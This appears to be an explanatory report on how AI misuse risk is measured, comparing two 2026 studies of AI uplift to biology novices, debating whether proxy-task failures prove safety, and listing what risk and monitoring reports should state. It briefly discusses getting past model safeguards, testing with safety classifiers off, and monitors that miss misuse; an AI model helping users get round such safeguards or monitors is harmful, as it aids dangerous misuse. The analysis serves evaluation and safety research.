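A proxy that only just reaches 0.25 would miss about one in six of the most dangerous cases. Such a proxy is good enough for deciding which models to test first, but far too weak to justify skipping further tests on a model with a low score. A correlation also doesn't show whether the proxy's results are consistently too low. If uplift on the real task were always three times the uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but the proxy would still badly understate the risk.

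The appendix illustrates its method with a proxy that has an 88% chance of being valid, but the calculation uses assumed values, not data. The proposal is most useful because it would create a habit of publishing how well a proxy predicts something before relying on it.

### Two biology studies that point in different directions

Biology is the hardest case for calibration. Two studies from February 2026 asked how much AI helps novices, and they got very different answers.

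Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks with one or the other. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks, done with a harmless virus, that together model how a virus is produced from a known genetic sequence.

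| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Completion of all three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | 0.78 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | About 0.2 to 3.0 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI raised novices' accuracy about 3.5-fold. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The effect is still large, and on three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI scored higher than experts who used only the internet.

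The laboratory result can be misread in the other direction. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of an effect large enough to worry about, but it can't exclude a doubling. A trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate.

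Other results from the laboratory suggest that AI gave some help. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

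Chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. If AI had the same effect on the odds of success in both studies, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The choice of models doesn't explain it, because both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory trial found less uplift even with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

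The most likely explanation is that answering a question is different from doing the work. In the laboratory, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment. AI also didn't help with one long task in the computer-based study. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so a model had less to add. But the result is hard to interpret because the instructions were missing a section and models sometimes refused to help.

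Neither study closely matches making a weapon. Scale AI, which ran the computer-based study with SecureBio and university researchers, points out that people would still have to turn what they learned into real-world action. The laboratory trial tested the steps separately and supplied the equipment and materials, which a malicious novice would have to obtain. The laboratory trial deserves more weight on the question of whether a novice could finish the practical work. The computer-based study is more informative about planning and solving problems on paper, and about actors who already have the practical skills.

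Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because participants were answering test questions, many of which may never have triggered a safeguard. The figure therefore doesn't show how models would respond to someone who asks for help with a weapon.

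Both results come from models that are now more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, and people have had more practice using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The dispute over proxies as proof of safety

Developers also use proxies to argue that a model is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of this argument. A team of experts lists the ways people could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then designs proxy tasks that the model would need to be able to do to help with any of them. If the model fails these tasks, even after further training to bring out the relevant skills, the developer concludes that it can't cause the catastrophe.

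In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept this logic but doubt that developers can support its assumptions. At the time, the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on similar reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would have to succeed at the proxy to do the dangerous task. Suppose a model fails a developer's test of whether it can find new software flaws. Criminals could still use it to trick employees into revealing their passwords, which doesn't require finding new flaws.

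Barnett and Thiergart also object that a model may fail a test because the testers did a poor job of bringing out its abilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. They conclude that a test can show a minimum level of capability but never a maximum.

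They are less pessimistic about misuse than about AI systems that act on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, rather than find everything the model could ever do. A developer can give its evaluators an advantage over the public, such as a version of the model without safety training. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download and modify.

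Clymer and colleagues also say the experts must be competitive with real users at finding dangerous strategies, and admit this could be hard to justify. Their main disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is about what should happen when the evidence falls short. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Clymer and colleagues would let developers combine several kinds of argument, including evidence about safeguards, to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below an agreed threshold.

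Calibration can test part of the disputed assumption. If a model fails the proxy task but succeeds in a close-match test, the proxy task isn't necessary for the real one. But failing to find such a model is weak evidence that the proxy task is necessary when few models have been checked. If six models fail both tests, the share of models failing the proxy that would succeed in the close-match test could still be as high as 39%. Models from the same company also tend to have similar strengths, so six models may provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

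Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case here. Failure on a proxy task can support the limited claim that a certain kind of actor, with tools like those in the test, is unlikely to succeed by the routes the evaluators considered. It can't show that a model is safe in general, and it no longer supports even the limited claim once better tools appear. NIST sensibly advises leaving a margin of safety, with a larger one for severe or uncertain risks, but there is no formula yet for how large it should be.

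### What a report should state

The laboratory trial published enough detail to fill in most of what a report on misuse risk needs:

| What to state | Entry for the laboratory trial |
|---|---|
| Match to real misuse | A safe proxy, divided into separate steps |
| Departures and their direction | Supplied laboratory and materials: success too high. Eight weeks, with no study outside the sessions: too low for a patient actor |
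| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off, so the help may be more than a public service would give |
| Model version | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added partway through |
| Date | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Detection rate | Not needed, because staff measured the samples that participants submitted |
| Uncertainty | Ratio of completion rates 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |

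A monitoring report needs to include the detection rate, how the provider estimated it, and which kinds of misuse the monitoring can't detect. "No cases detected" should become something like "no cases detected among 50 million conversations, with an estimated detection rate of 10%, which is compatible with up to about 30 cases". A report that corrects for detector errors or reweights the mix of tasks should give both the original and adjusted figures.

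NIST also asks developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including the number of runs and the model's settings, and to explain how the test tasks relate to the misuse they are worried about. If two tests disagree, the report should include both and lean towards caution. A developer who published only the laboratory trial or only the computer-based study would mislead readers about what AI could do for a novice in 2025.

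People who build products on a model need this information too. In comments on NIST's first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society warned that tests of a model by itself often fail to predict the risks of applications built on it, partly because companies that adapt the model may weaken its safeguards. The two groups asked developers to make clear how uncertain any conclusion from a proxy is. The safest place to state that uncertainty is in the same sentence as the conclusion, since people will often quote that sentence without the rest of the report.
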